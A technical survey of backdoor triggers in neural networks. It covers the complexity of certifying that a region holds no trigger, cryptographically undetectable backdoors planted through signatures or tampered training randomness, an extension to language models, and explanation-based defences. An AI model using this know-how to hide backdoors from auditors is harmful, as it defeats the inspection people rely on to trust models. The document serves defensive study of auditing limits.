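The bound can be far above the true success rate, because it equals the success rate of a stronger attacker who can choose a different pattern in P for every input. Consider a classifier that accepts a black-and-white image only if its top-left three-by-three corner matches its bottom-right one. An attacker who controls the top-left corner can get any rejected image accepted by copying the bottom-right corner into it. The region is never safe for a rejected image, so q is 0 and the bound is 100%. But a trigger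 has to be the same on every image, and if all images are equally likely, any fixed pattern works on only one rejected image in 512.

*Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* argues that methods that certify each input separately give loose bounds for universal perturbations and backdoors because they ignore the requirement that all inputs share the same pattern. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (2024) concludes that a verifier has to analyse several inputs together to use this requirement.

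### Three claims about a region

The copying classifier shows that the order of "every input" and "some pattern" matters. The table separates three claims about a region P, where p is a pattern that fills P.

| Claim | In symbols | Equivalent statement |
|---|---|---|
| One pattern in P produces class c on every input | There is a p such that f(x_outside P; p) = c for all x | P contains all the features of some absolute explanation of c |
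| Every input has a pattern in P that changes its decision | For every x there is a p such that f(x_outside P; p) ≠ f(x) | P is a global contrastive reason |
| No pattern in P ever changes a decision | f(x_outside P; p) = f(x) for all x and all p | The features outside P are a global sufficient set |

The terms "global contrastive reason" and "global sufficient reason" (the same thing as a global sufficient set) come from Bassan and colleagues. Both refer to sets of feature positions, without values. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) instead uses "global contrastive explanation" for a pattern of values that forces a different class, which is much closer to a perfect trigger.

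A region can contain a perfect trigger without being a global contrastive reason. In the four-feature example, {s, t} contains the perfect trigger s = t = 1. But when a = b = 1, the classifier accepts the input whatever s and t are, so no pattern in {s, t} changes that decision. A global contrastive reason for this classifier needs at least three of the four features. Conversely, a region can be a global contrastive reason and contain no perfect trigger. In the copying classifier, the top-left corner contains no perfect trigger for either class, but it is a global contrastive reason because changing one of its pixels can make the classifier reject any accepted image, and copying pixels into it can make the classifier accept any rejected one.

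Bassan and colleagues prove that a global contrastive reason overlaps every explanation of every decision. So a single explanation that avoids P shows that P is not a global contrastive reason. It also rules out a perfect trigger for c in P, unless the explained input is already in class c, as when a = b = 1 in the example.

The strongest certificate is a proof that no pattern in P ever changes a decision. It rules out every trigger in P, whatever its success rate, including patterns made for a single input. A verifier can test whether this holds by using two copies of the network to search for two inputs that agree outside P but receive different classes.

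If a classifier ignores two regions in this way, it also ignores their union. Changing the features in the first region produces a new input with the same decision. The classifier ignores the second region on every input, including this new one, so changing that region as well leaves the decision the same. Regions that are safe for only one input cannot always be combined like this. In the four-feature example, {b, t} and {b, s} were each safe for a particular input, but their union was not.

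Bassan and colleagues prove that a classifier has only one minimal global sufficient set, even though a single decision can have exponentially many explanations. A feature belongs to this set exactly when changing it alone alters the decision on at least one input. In the four-feature example, the set is {a, b} for the intended rule and {a, b, s, t} for the backdoored one. This result requires a domain that contains every combination of feature values. If two features always had the same value, either could replace the other, and there could be two minimal sets.

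This claim is usually false for image classifiers. Almost any pixel can change the decision on some image already close to the boundary between two classes, so a network that uses the whole image probably ignores very few pixels. A developer can make the claim true for a chosen region by cropping that region out before the image reaches the network, but not for the parts the network needs.

A weaker version requires only that the features outside P determine the decision most of the time. In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) measure the probability that two random inputs receive the same class when they agree on a chosen set of features. Their algorithm looks for a set of limited size that maximizes this probability, and it needs only the classifier's predictions, not its weights.

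A few features can predict the class with high probability even when the classifier has a trigger. Suppose the trigger in the four-feature example were a pattern of nine black-and-white pixels instead of s = t = 1. If all inputs were equally likely, two inputs that agreed on a and b would receive the same class 99.7% of the time. An algorithm whose score may be up to one percentage point below the best possible could therefore return {a, b}, even though the classifier accepts every input containing the pattern.

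### The test for protected features

Darwiche and Hirth study the same question in their work on discrimination, where the relevant features are known in advance. They call a classifier biased if it makes at least one biased decision. Bassan and colleagues point out that a classifier is therefore unbiased exactly when its decisions don't depend on any of its protected features. If P is the set of protected features, this is the claim that no pattern in P ever changes a decision.

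A fair decision can reveal a biased classifier. Lisa applies to the college that made the biased decision to admit Bob. She has good grades, passed the exam, is not male and comes from a rich town. One explanation of her admission is her grades and exam result, so changing her protected features could not alter the decision. The other is her grades and home town. Home town is a protected feature, and by Darwiche and Hirth's result, its appearance in an explanation is enough to show that the classifier is biased. The bias affects two other applicants, Heather and Nancy. Both have good grades, failed the exam and are not male, but the college admits Heather, who comes from a rich town, and rejects Nancy, who does not.

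The proof depends on minimality. If changing the protected features never altered the decision on any input that contains the explanation, the explanation would guarantee the decision without those features, so it would not be minimal. A larger sufficient set from an approximate verifier may contain irrelevant features, so it does not support the same conclusion.

To avoid listing every explanation of a decision, Darwiche and Hirth combine them into one formula, the complete reason, which is true when at least one explanation holds. When the four-feature classifier rejects the input a = 0, b = 1, s = t = 0, the complete reason is

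a = 0 and (s = 0 or t = 0).

Replacing every condition on the other features with "true" shows whether s and t can alter this decision. This leaves "s = 0 or t = 0", which can be false, so changing s and t can alter the decision. If t is the only protected feature, s = 0 also becomes "true". The whole formula is then always true, so changing t alone cannot alter the decision.

For a backdoor, nobody knows which features to protect. An MNIST image has about 3 × 10^20 sets of nine pixels, of which 676 are three-by-three squares. A lender can also require its classifier to ignore gender altogether, but a digit classifier has to use the pixels where a trigger might be hidden.

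## How hard the necessary computations are

Ruling out triggers takes many verifier calls, and each call can be slow. Complexity theory describes how the work grows with the size of the problem. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if doubling the size multiplies the work by at most a roughly constant factor. A yes-or-no question is in the class NP if every "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" does. For example, "Can changing these pixels alter the decision?" is in NP, because one image with an altered decision proves the answer is yes. "Are the remaining pixels sufficient for the decision?" is in coNP, because the same image proves the answer is no.

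The second level of the polynomial hierarchy contains harder questions, such as whether some trigger pattern works on every image. A tester who guesses the right pattern still has to answer a coNP question to confirm that it works. Questions of this form make up the class Σ₂ᵖ. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Most researchers believe that problems complete for NP or coNP have no polynomial-time algorithm, and that those complete for Σ₂ᵖ are harder still, but nobody has proved either. *Completeness in the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy* (Schaefer and Umans, 2008) lists more than 80 problems that are complete for the second level or a higher one.

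The table ranks the main questions for a ReLU network with yes-or-no features. As before, P is a region of the input and c is the target class.

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Does changing this one feature alter the decision on this input? | Polynomial time |
| Is this set sufficient for this input? | coNP-complete |
| Does this pattern produce class c on every input? | coNP-complete |
| Does the network ignore P on every input? | coNP-complete |
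| Does this input have a sufficient set of at most k features? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does P contain a perfect trigger for c? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is there a perfect trigger for c with at most k features? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

### Minimal and smallest explanations

Checking a sufficient set is in coNP even when pixels can take any value in a range. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) uses a list of which ReLU units are active as evidence that the decision can change. Once the list is fixed, the network is linear, and an algorithm for linear constraints can find a matching image in polynomial time.

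Because checking sufficiency is coNP-complete, some sufficient sets probably have no short proof of sufficiency. If every sufficient set had one, NP would equal coNP, which few researchers expect.

The deletion algorithm finds a minimal explanation with one check per feature. Finding a smallest explanation is harder. Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that deciding whether an input has a sufficient set of at most k features is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for neural networks. Bassan and colleagues explain that there are exponentially many candidate sets and that checking even one is coNP-complete. Bassan, Eliav and Gur extend the result to continuous inputs, and also prove that finding a set at most n^(1/2−ε) times the size of the smallest one is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for any ε > 0, where n is the number of features.

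A tester often doesn't need the smallest explanation, because one check is enough to decide whether a region is safe for an input. With 1,000 images and 676 positions for a three-by-three stamp, computing the previous section's limit on success rates takes 676,000 checks. That is a lot of work, but each check is a coNP problem.

Some questions about single features are easier. Bassan and colleagues show that a feature belongs to every explanation of a decision exactly when changing it alone can alter the decision. For a black-and-white MNIST image, running the network 784 more times finds all such pixels. However, deciding whether a pixel belongs to at least one explanation is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Darwiche and Hirth's test for bias depends on this harder question, because a classifier is biased if a protected feature appears in even one explanation.

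### Perfect triggers and short implicants

Even a network with one hidden layer can make it hard to find a perfect trigger. The four-feature classifier can be written as such a network. Its two hidden units compute

max(0, a + b − 1) and max(0, s + t − 1),

and the network accepts if their sum is positive. Each unit outputs 1 if both of its features are 1, and 0 otherwise. A unit can represent a longer term in the same way, with 1 − a in place of a for a negated feature. One hidden layer is therefore enough for any formula that consists of terms joined by "or".

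Suppose such a formula has at most three literals in each term, and its variables are split into two groups, u and w. Deciding whether some setting of u makes the formula true for every setting of w is called QSAT₂, and it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. *Improved inapproximability factors for some Σp2 minimization problems* (Dick and Umans, 2009) describes how the hardness of several problems about implicants follows from it. If u contains the pixels in P and w contains all the others, QSAT₂ is exactly the problem of deciding whether P contains a perfect trigger. The problem therefore remains hard even when we know which pixels a trigger would have to occupy.

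The difficulty depends on the size of the region. A three-by-three region of black-and-white pixels has only 512 patterns, so 346,112 coNP checks cover every pattern in all 676 positions of an MNIST image. A region of 100 pixels has about 10^30 patterns. A single input outside class c for which P is safe would rule out all of them as perfect triggers, but such an input may not exist even when P contains no perfect trigger, as with the copying classifier.

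If the trigger's position is unknown, the tester has to look for short implicants, because a perfect trigger with at most k features is an implicant with at most k literals. Umans studied the problem of finding short implicants in *The minimum equivalent DNF problem and shortest implicants* (2002). *Explainability via Short Formulas* (2022) credits him with proving that deciding whether a formula has an implicant of at most k literals is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

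This result carries over to neural networks because ReLU units can simulate logic gates. For inputs u and v that are each 0 or 1:

- "not u" is 1 − u
- "u and v" is max(0, u + v − 1)
- "u or v" is 1 − max(0, 1 − u − v)

Replacing every gate in a circuit in this way gives a network of about the same size with the same output on every yes-or-no input. The network's perfect triggers for class 1 are exactly the implicants of the circuit. Any method that could rule out perfect triggers of size k for every network would therefore also solve Umans's problem. This holds whether the size is exactly k or at most k, because adding any features to a smaller perfect trigger leaves it perfect.

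An approximate answer would also be useful, since a tester may only want to know whether the smallest perfect trigger has about ten pixels or several hundred. Dick and Umans consider the problem of finding the smallest part of a known implicant that is still an implicant. Here, the tester has a perfect trigger and wants to know how much of it is needed. Getting within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest size is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, where n is the size of the problem. Even that guarantee would be weak, because returning the whole known trigger is at most n times too large. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) shows that finding the smallest part exactly remains Σ₂ᵖ-hard when every term except the known implicant has only a few literals. The corresponding network has one hidden layer, and all but one of its units depend on just a few pixels.

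The approximation result also holds for triggers at unknown positions if we modify the formula. Suppose the known implicant sets m variables to 1. For each original variable x, the new formula has m + 1 new variables, whose parity is odd if an odd number of them are 1. If x is outside the known implicant, the condition "the parity is odd" replaces it. If x is inside, the pair of alternatives "x is 1, or the parity is odd" replaces it. A trigger with at most m features cannot determine the parity, because it leaves at least one of the m + 1 variables free.

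A small trigger can now force the variables in the known implicant to be 1, but it cannot force them to be 0 or fix any other variables. The smallest perfect trigger in the new problem is therefore the same size as the smallest part of the known implicant that is still an implicant. Since the new problem is at most about n² in size, approximating the smallest perfect trigger to within a factor close to the square root of the problem's size is Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

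Attackers usually prefer small triggers, but there are still about 1.5 × 10^23 ways to choose nine pixels in a black-and-white MNIST image and set their values. *The Parameterized Complexity of Reasoning Problems Beyond NP* (2013) studies whether a small k makes it easier to find an implicant that fixes only k variables within a larger implicant that is already known. It proves this problem complete for the class ∃ᵏ∀*, in which some choice of k items must work for every setting of the other variables. This suggests that even for small k, a single solver query cannot generally replace the search through patterns.

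Pham and Sun's definition makes the problem easier because it concerns only a chosen set of test images. Anyone can check a proposed trigger by adding it to each image, running the network and counting the successes. Ruling out such triggers is therefore in coNP, and a solver can handle it in one large query with a copy of the network for each image.

### Global questions that are easier

The strongest claim about a region P is that no pattern in it ever changes a decision. This claim is easier to decide than whether P contains a perfect trigger. Two inputs that agree outside P but receive different classes are enough to refute the claim, whereas showing that P contains a perfect trigger requires proving that one pattern works on every input.

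Bassan and colleagues find the same pattern for sufficient sets. For neural networks, finding the smallest sufficient set for a single input is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, but finding the smallest global sufficient set is only coNP-complete. The global problem is easier because a classifier has just one minimal global sufficient set, so the deletion algorithm finds it whatever order it tries the features in. For decision trees, finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-complete for a single input but takes polynomial time globally.

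The order is reversed for linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. For a single input, each feature's value and weight determine how much it contributes, so a smallest sufficient set is easy to find. Across all inputs, a feature with a tiny weight matters only if the other features can bring the sum very close to the threshold. Checking this is a version of the subset-sum problem, and the global question is coNP-complete.

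The strongest certificate remains hard to obtain despite these results, because the claim it would establish is usually false for image classifiers. A faster method of deciding the claim would usually just show sooner that it is false.

### Averages over a dataset

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, give polynomial-time algorithms for computing global explanations of any model, including neural networks. Like Koriche and Bounia, they require an explanation to hold only on average. Let x and z be random inputs from some distribution. The score of a set S is

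v(S) = E_x [ Pr_z ( f(z) = f(x), given that z and x agree on S ) ],

where E_x is the average over x. The set is a global δ-sufficient set if its score is at least δ.

The fast algorithm uses a fixed dataset as the distribution, runs the model once on each input, and then compares the classes of inputs that agree on S. It starts with all the features and repeatedly drops the one whose removal lowers the score least, stopping when any further removal would bring the score below δ. The result is minimal because adding features never lowers the average score. For explanations of a single input, however, adding a feature can lower the probability, and finding a minimal set remains NP-hard for neural networks even over a fixed dataset.

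These explanations cannot certify that a trigger is absent, because the algorithm uses only the model's decisions on the dataset. Two networks that classify every image in the dataset the same way get the same scores, even if one has a backdoor. In the four-feature example, 12 of the 16 inputs do not contain the trigger s = t = 1. If the dataset consists of those 12, the set {a, b} gets a perfect score of 1, although the classifier accepts every input that contains the trigger.

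A few triggered images in the dataset may not help either. If the trigger changes the class of one image out of N, the score of any set falls by less than 2/N. With 10,000 images, the drop is less than 0.02 percentage points, so a set that scored 99.95% without the backdoor would still pass a threshold of 99.9%. Setting δ to 1 removes this tolerance, but only for triggers that occur in the dataset.

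### Probabilistic explanations

Wäldchen and colleagues (2021) proposed a similar relaxation for explanations of single decisions. As Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets*, describe it, a set S is δ-relevant for an input x if

Pr_z ( f(z) = f(x), given that z and x agree on S ) ≥ δ,

where every combination of the freed yes-or-no features is equally likely. If δ is 1, S is an ordinary sufficient set.

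As with anchors, a trigger can be too rare to violate a probabilistic guarantee. Suppose the trigger consists of 30 black-and-white pixels, all of them free. A random combination of pixels contains it about once in a billion times, while a 99.9999% guarantee allows one failure in a million, so the guarantee would hold even with about a thousand different triggers of this size. If each pixel has 256 brightness levels, a trigger that requires exact values for only four pixels is even rarer, at about one in four billion.

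The guarantee does rule out some smaller triggers. If the explained input is outside the target class and all the features of a perfect trigger are free, the decision changes whenever the trigger appears. A perfect trigger with 19 black-and-white pixels would appear in about two of every million combinations of pixel values, which is too often for a 99.9999% guarantee. A 20-pixel trigger would appear in slightly less than one in a million, so the guarantee allows it. An estimate from random samples is even weaker, because finding the 30-pixel trigger would take about a billion samples on average.

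Exact probabilities are also hard to compute. Izza and colleagues prove that checking whether a single set is δ-relevant is hard for PP, a class of problems about whether at least half of all possibilities meet a condition. Finding a smallest δ-relevant set is complete for NP^PP, in which an algorithm guesses a candidate and then solves a PP problem to check it.

The deletion algorithm does not reliably work for these sets, because it relies on a valid explanation staying valid when more features are fixed. For example, the classifier accepts the four-feature input a = b = 1, s = t = 0. With only a fixed, the probability of acceptance is 5/8. Fixing s at 0 as well lowers it to 1/2, because the trigger can no longer cause acceptance. With δ = 0.6, {a} is therefore a valid explanation but {a, s} is not.

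To prevent it, Izza and colleagues propose limiting instead the probability that a random input both agrees with x on S and receives a different class. This makes minimal sets computable in polynomial time for decision trees. For finding triggers, however, this definition is even less useful. A random black-and-white image has less than a one-in-a-million chance of agreeing with x on any 20 chosen pixels. If the limit is one in a million, any 20 pixels qualify, even if the classifier gives a different class to all other images with those pixel values.

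### Realistic inputs

Limiting explanations to realistic inputs can make them harder to compute, even for a very simple classifier. Suppose a classifier uses only the first pixel, which is white in x. If every combination of pixels is allowed, the only explanation is that the first pixel is white. But suppose a neural network filters out unrealistic images. The empty set is then sufficient if this network rejects every image whose first pixel is black. Deciding whether it does is coNP-complete.

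This example illustrates Amir and colleagues' result that the task is generally at least as hard as explaining the detector, so a tester may do more work for a weaker guarantee. Checking a set is still in coNP, because an image that the detector accepts but the classifier puts in a different class proves the set insufficient. The deletion algorithm also still works.

### Networks that are easier to check

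Completeness results describe the hardest cases. A verifier may still quickly prove what a tester needs about a particular trained network, but its speed on such networks has to be measured. Bassan, Eliav and Gur note that their results do not directly determine the running times of heuristic methods.

Some kinds of model are easy to check in every case, such as the decision-DNNF, a circuit that branches on one variable at a time and can split a problem into parts with no variables in common. *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2023) notes that checking whether a term is an implicant of such a circuit takes linear time. If a developer could convert a classifier into a small decision-DNNF, checking all 346,112 patterns for three-by-three black-and-white stamps would be practical. But the conversion itself can be hard, because the circuit may be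 exponentially larger than the network.

Bassan, Eliav and Gur avoid the search by training a network to output an explanation along with each decision. The training rewards small sets of features that preserve the decision when the other features change. In one version, an adversarial attack looks for changes that break the explanation. Producing explanations this way is much faster than searching for them afterwards, but a failed attack does not prove that a set is sufficient. If the attacker trains the network, the explanations are no more trustworthy than the decisions. A verifier would still have to check each set.

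An attacker may also build a network that is hard to verify. The completeness results show only that hard cases probably exist, not how to build them. Reliably hiding a backdoor requires cryptographic assumptions that some problems are hard on average.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Completeness results do not give the number of steps a hard problem takes, so researchers have often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) for more precise estimates. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some setting of n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of three literals to be true. Under ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

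In October 2026, the AI company OpenAI published a proof that the hypothesis is false. As the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm takes a number of steps that is polynomial in the size of the formula, multiplied by

2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute ETH and also its strong version, SETH, because SETH implies ETH. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model had independently found the core of another such algorithm on 16 October. Both results have proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. By late November, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) had reported a simpler refutation.

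Any lower bound on the time needed to explain or verify a network loses its support if its proof assumed ETH or SETH. Fortnow points out that such bounds may still be true, but they now need a different argument. The completeness results in the table do not depend on either hypothesis, because their proofs only translate one problem into another. P versus NP, the question of whether every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm, remains open.

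The new algorithm does not even improve the best known worst-case running times for NP problems in general. Fortnow gives the example of subset sum, for which a translation into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating a neural network would probably cause the same problem. Trying every combination of 20 free black-and-white pixels means running the network about a million times. A translation into 3-SAT would also need variables for the calculations inside the network, and these variables can far outnumber the free pixels.

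The algorithm has no practical effect on verifiers. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of it will ever outperform conflict-driven clause learning, the standard method in practical SAT solvers.

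## Backdoors designed to be undetectable

Cryptography needs a way to generate problems that are almost always hard to solve, and an attacker can use the same problems to hide a backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that there are backdoors no efficient test can detect.

Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy on applications it has kept back. But the company holds a secret key that lets it get any loan approved by changing a few minor details of the application, such as the last digits of the amount.

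### What undetectable means

The definition compares an honest training procedure, which outputs a network h, with an attacker's procedure, which outputs a network h̃ and a secret key. Anyone with the key can turn an input x into a nearby input that h̃ puts in the other class. The change may differ between inputs, so the definition covers more than the fixed stamps that Pham and Sun consider.

A test is any algorithm A that runs in polynomial time and outputs 1 or 0. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test,

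|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]| ≤ negl(n).

Here n is a security parameter, comparable to the length of a cryptographic key, and negl(n) shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other inverse power of n. The probabilities include the randomness of training.

The paper has one theorem for inspectors who can only query the network and two for inspectors who see everything.

| What the inspector sees | Networks covered | Assumption |
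|---|---|---|
| Only the network's outputs | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| All weights and the training data | One hidden layer of cosine units with random weights ("random Fourier features") | Certain lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers |
| All weights and the training data | One hidden layer of ReLU units with random weights | Sparse PCA is hard |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the lattice problems concern its shortest vectors. Sparse PCA is the problem of detecting whether data vary unusually strongly along a hidden direction that involves only a few features. Its hardness follows from that of planted clique, the problem of detecting a group of mutually connected nodes hidden in a random graph.

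In both full-weights theorems, the attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. With random Fourier features, the same small change activates the backdoor on every input. This change alters only d^(1/c) of the d input features, for any constant c the attacker chooses. For c = 4, that would be 10 features out of 10,000.

### A trigger that verifiers cannot find

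The theorem for arbitrary classifiers relies on digital signatures. A signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but anyone can check. The backdoored network differs from the original only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a tester would have to forge one to see any difference. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) applied the idea to image classifiers in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*.

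This theorem also matters to an auditor who has the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that even with a full description of the backdoored network, no efficient procedure can find an input on which it differs from the original.

Suppose the auditor runs the deletion algorithm and frees the features that can hold a signature, which could not change the original network's decision on this input. In the backdoored network, a valid signature can change the decision, so a sound verifier cannot prove that the remaining features are sufficient. An efficient verifier also cannot return a counterexample, because every counterexample contains a valid signature. The verifier therefore stops without an answer, the algorithm puts features back, and the auditor never sees a triggered input.

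The weights may still reveal this backdoor, because the theorem does not guarantee that the part of the network that checks signatures is hidden. An auditor might recognise that part, or notice that the verifier stalls on this network but not on networks without a backdoor.

A captured triggered input would also have an unusual explanation. In the four-feature example, the explanation of a triggered input was the trigger alone. Here the signature covers the rest of the input, so changing almost any feature invalidates the signature, and the network goes back to its original rule. If that rule still gives the original class, nearly every feature belongs to every explanation of the triggered decision. The auditor can discover this by changing one feature at a time. However, Goldwasser and colleagues mention a variant that tolerates small changes to the input, and even many captured examples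 would not help anyone produce new ones.

### Why a sound auditor cannot certify honest networks

For backdoors that are undetectable from the weights, the definition has a direct consequence for certificates. Let A be an auditor that outputs 1 when it certifies a network. Suppose it runs in polynomial time and never certifies a backdoored network, so that Pr[A(h̃) = 1] = 0. The definition then gives

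Pr[A(h) = 1] ≤ negl(n).

The auditor almost never certifies an honest network either. Tolerating some mistakes hardly helps, because the auditor certifies honest and backdoored networks at about the same rate. To certify 90% of honest networks, it would also have to certify about 90% of backdoored ones.

The argument uses only the auditor's output and running time, so it applies to any auditing procedure that takes polynomial time. The auditor may compute prime implicant explanations for thousands of inputs, look for explanations that do not overlap, or estimate how often a region is safe. The result also covers an auditor who stops every verifier call after a polynomial number of steps. The auditor fails on almost every honest network that the training procedure produces, whereas the completeness results concern only the hardest cases.

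Goldwasser and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about adversarial examples. If an undetectable backdoor existed for a training algorithm whose classifiers never have adversarial examples, an attacker could produce a classifier with an adversarial example for every input. No efficient test could distinguish this classifier from the robust ones.

If an efficient auditor never certifies a backdoored network but certifies a substantial share of the honest networks from some training procedure, then no backdoor for that procedure can be undetectable from the weights. A developer can therefore try to rule out undetectable backdoors by training networks that are easy to verify, such as ones that come with a small equivalent decision-DNNF. The 2022 theorems do not cover training procedures that produce such networks.

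### Limits of the 2022 theorems

The definition of undetectability does not rule out detection by an auditor with unlimited time, who could compute every explanation exactly. For random Fourier features, Goldwasser and colleagues note that a polynomial number of samples contains enough information to tell tampered weights from untampered ones, but there is no known fast way to use that information. An exact verifier may also finish on a small network.

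The full-weights theorems cover few of the networks in use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that they apply only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Ordinary training adjusts the weights of every layer, and nobody knows how to describe the resulting distribution mathematically. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) gives this as the reason it has no full proof of undetectability for modern networks. Defences that examine the weights failed against its backdoor in experiments, which is weaker evidence than a proof covering every efficient test.

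The argument also does not rule out some narrow certificates. A network with a signature backdoor may have no three-by-three stamp that works on many images, because each signature is valid for only one message. An efficient auditor might then correctly certify that no such stamp exists, but this certificate would not rule out the backdoor.

### Backdoors that unlimited time does not reveal

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, dropped the limit on the inspector's computing time. Their theorem covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

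- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input features into m numbers.
- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

For these networks, the probability distributions of honest and backdoored weights differ by at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. So an auditor that never certifies a backdoored network will certify an honest one with at most about that probability, no matter how long it computes. If n is 10,000 times m, this bound is about 1%. That is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense, and the paper describes a fast test that distinguishes the two kinds of network with an advantage of about this size.

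Unlike the triggers considered so far, this backdoor keeps the network's output almost the same when a secret list of changes, +1 or −1 for each feature, is applied to any input. The danger is that the network fails to react to a large change. In one experiment with pictures of clothing, the network's internal representation of an ankle boot was much closer to that of an altered picture of the same boot than to that of another ankle boot. A certificate that no pattern changes a decision would therefore not rule out this backdoor.

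Honestly trained networks of this kind also contain such pairs of inputs, but no efficient algorithm can find them. The attacker's advantage is knowing where they are. Even a complete set of exact explanations could not reveal whether a network's trainer has this knowledge, because explanations describe only how the network responds to inputs.

Bogdanov and colleagues also find that the backdoor for random Fourier features gives its owner no real advantage, because anyone can efficiently find adversarial examples that are at least as strong. Honest networks in that family are therefore just as vulnerable, and an auditor is right to refuse to certify that they withstand changes of this size.

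Kalavasis and colleagues extend backdoors that are undetectable from the weights to a wider class of networks and to language models. Their method uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs with the same behaviour. Bogdanov and colleagues object that the method is far from practical, and that even the networks without a backdoor must contain obfuscated circuits.

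### What a cryptographic breakthrough would change

Anthropic and OpenAI announced advances in cryptography in late 2026. The effect of such advances on undetectable backdoors depends on which problem they solve. The theorem for arbitrary classifiers requires only that some one-way function exists, so breaking one signature scheme would not refute it. The theorem about random Fourier features assumes that at least one of two lattice problems is hard, and this assumption would fail only if both had polynomial-time quantum algorithms. A fast algorithm for sparse PCA would undermine the theorem about ReLU networks, even if both lattice problems remained hard.

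Part of the 2026 result by Bogdanov and colleagues would still hold if someone found a fast algorithm for lattice problems. Anyone might then be able to find the pairs of inputs that only the attacker can find now. But the weights of networks with and without the backdoor would be as similar as before, because that part of the proof uses no cryptographic assumption.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not contradict any of these assumptions, because they require only that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. The new 3-SAT algorithm takes longer than polynomial time.

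### Detecting a trigger when someone uses it

An auditor who cannot find a backdoor in advance may still be able to recognise a triggered input when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original classifier f.
2. Chance picks an input x* from that distribution as the trigger.
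3. The attacker chooses a backdoored classifier f* that gives x* a different class from f but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to tell which.

The random choice of trigger is essential. An attacker who knew x* before choosing f could make the two cases look identical.

With unlimited time, the defender can almost always win if ε is much smaller than 1/V, where V is the VC dimension of the class of possible classifiers. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible combination. The defender repeatedly relearns the classifier from small samples of inputs labeled by the classifier itself, which rarely include an altered input. If most of the relearned versions disagree with the classifier about the input being checked, the defender rejects that input.

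If a polynomial-time algorithm can learn a class of classifiers, an efficient defender can protect classifiers in that class against sufficiently rare backdoors. Christiano and colleagues prove that general polynomial-size circuits have no efficient defence, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist.

Their defence for decision trees is much simpler and is closely related to explanations. It assumes that all combinations of yes-or-no features are equally likely, and rejects any input that reaches an unusually deep leaf. The features tested on the way to a leaf are a sufficient set for the decision, so the defence rejects inputs whose sufficient set is large.

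A similar argument works for any classifier with such features. Suppose x* has a sufficient set of t features under f and one of t* features under f*. Every input that agrees with x* on both sets gets the class f(x*) from f and the different class f*(x*) from f*. These inputs make up at least a share 2^−(t + t*) of all inputs, and the two classifiers differ on at most a share ε. Therefore

t + t* ≥ log₂(1/ε).

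If a backdoor affects one input in a trillion, for example, the two explanations must have at least 40 features in total. If the explanation of the original classifier's decision on x* has only 10 features, the backdoored classifier's explanation must have at least 30, so an unusually long explanation can be a warning sign.

An example that Thomas Read found for the paper illustrates this. The original classifier is f = xₙ ∧ xₙ₋₁, and the backdoored one is equivalent to

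f* = (x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ … ∧ xₙ₋₁) ∨ (xₙ ∧ xₙ₋₁).

The original and backdoored classifiers differ only on the input in which xₙ is 0 and every other feature is 1. The original classifier rejects this input because xₙ = 0, which is a one-feature explanation. The backdoored classifier accepts it, and the only explanation contains the other n − 1 features. Read wrote f* as a formula in which every gate receives every combination of its inputs at least one time in eight, so looking for unusual gate activity would not expose the trigger. Explanations do, because they do not depend on how the formula is written.

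For images, the bound is much less useful. If the original network needs 200 black-and-white pixels to explain a decision, the bound puts no limit on the triggered explanation unless ε is below 2^−200. Real images are also far from equally likely, and computing their explanations may take too long for a system that must respond immediately.

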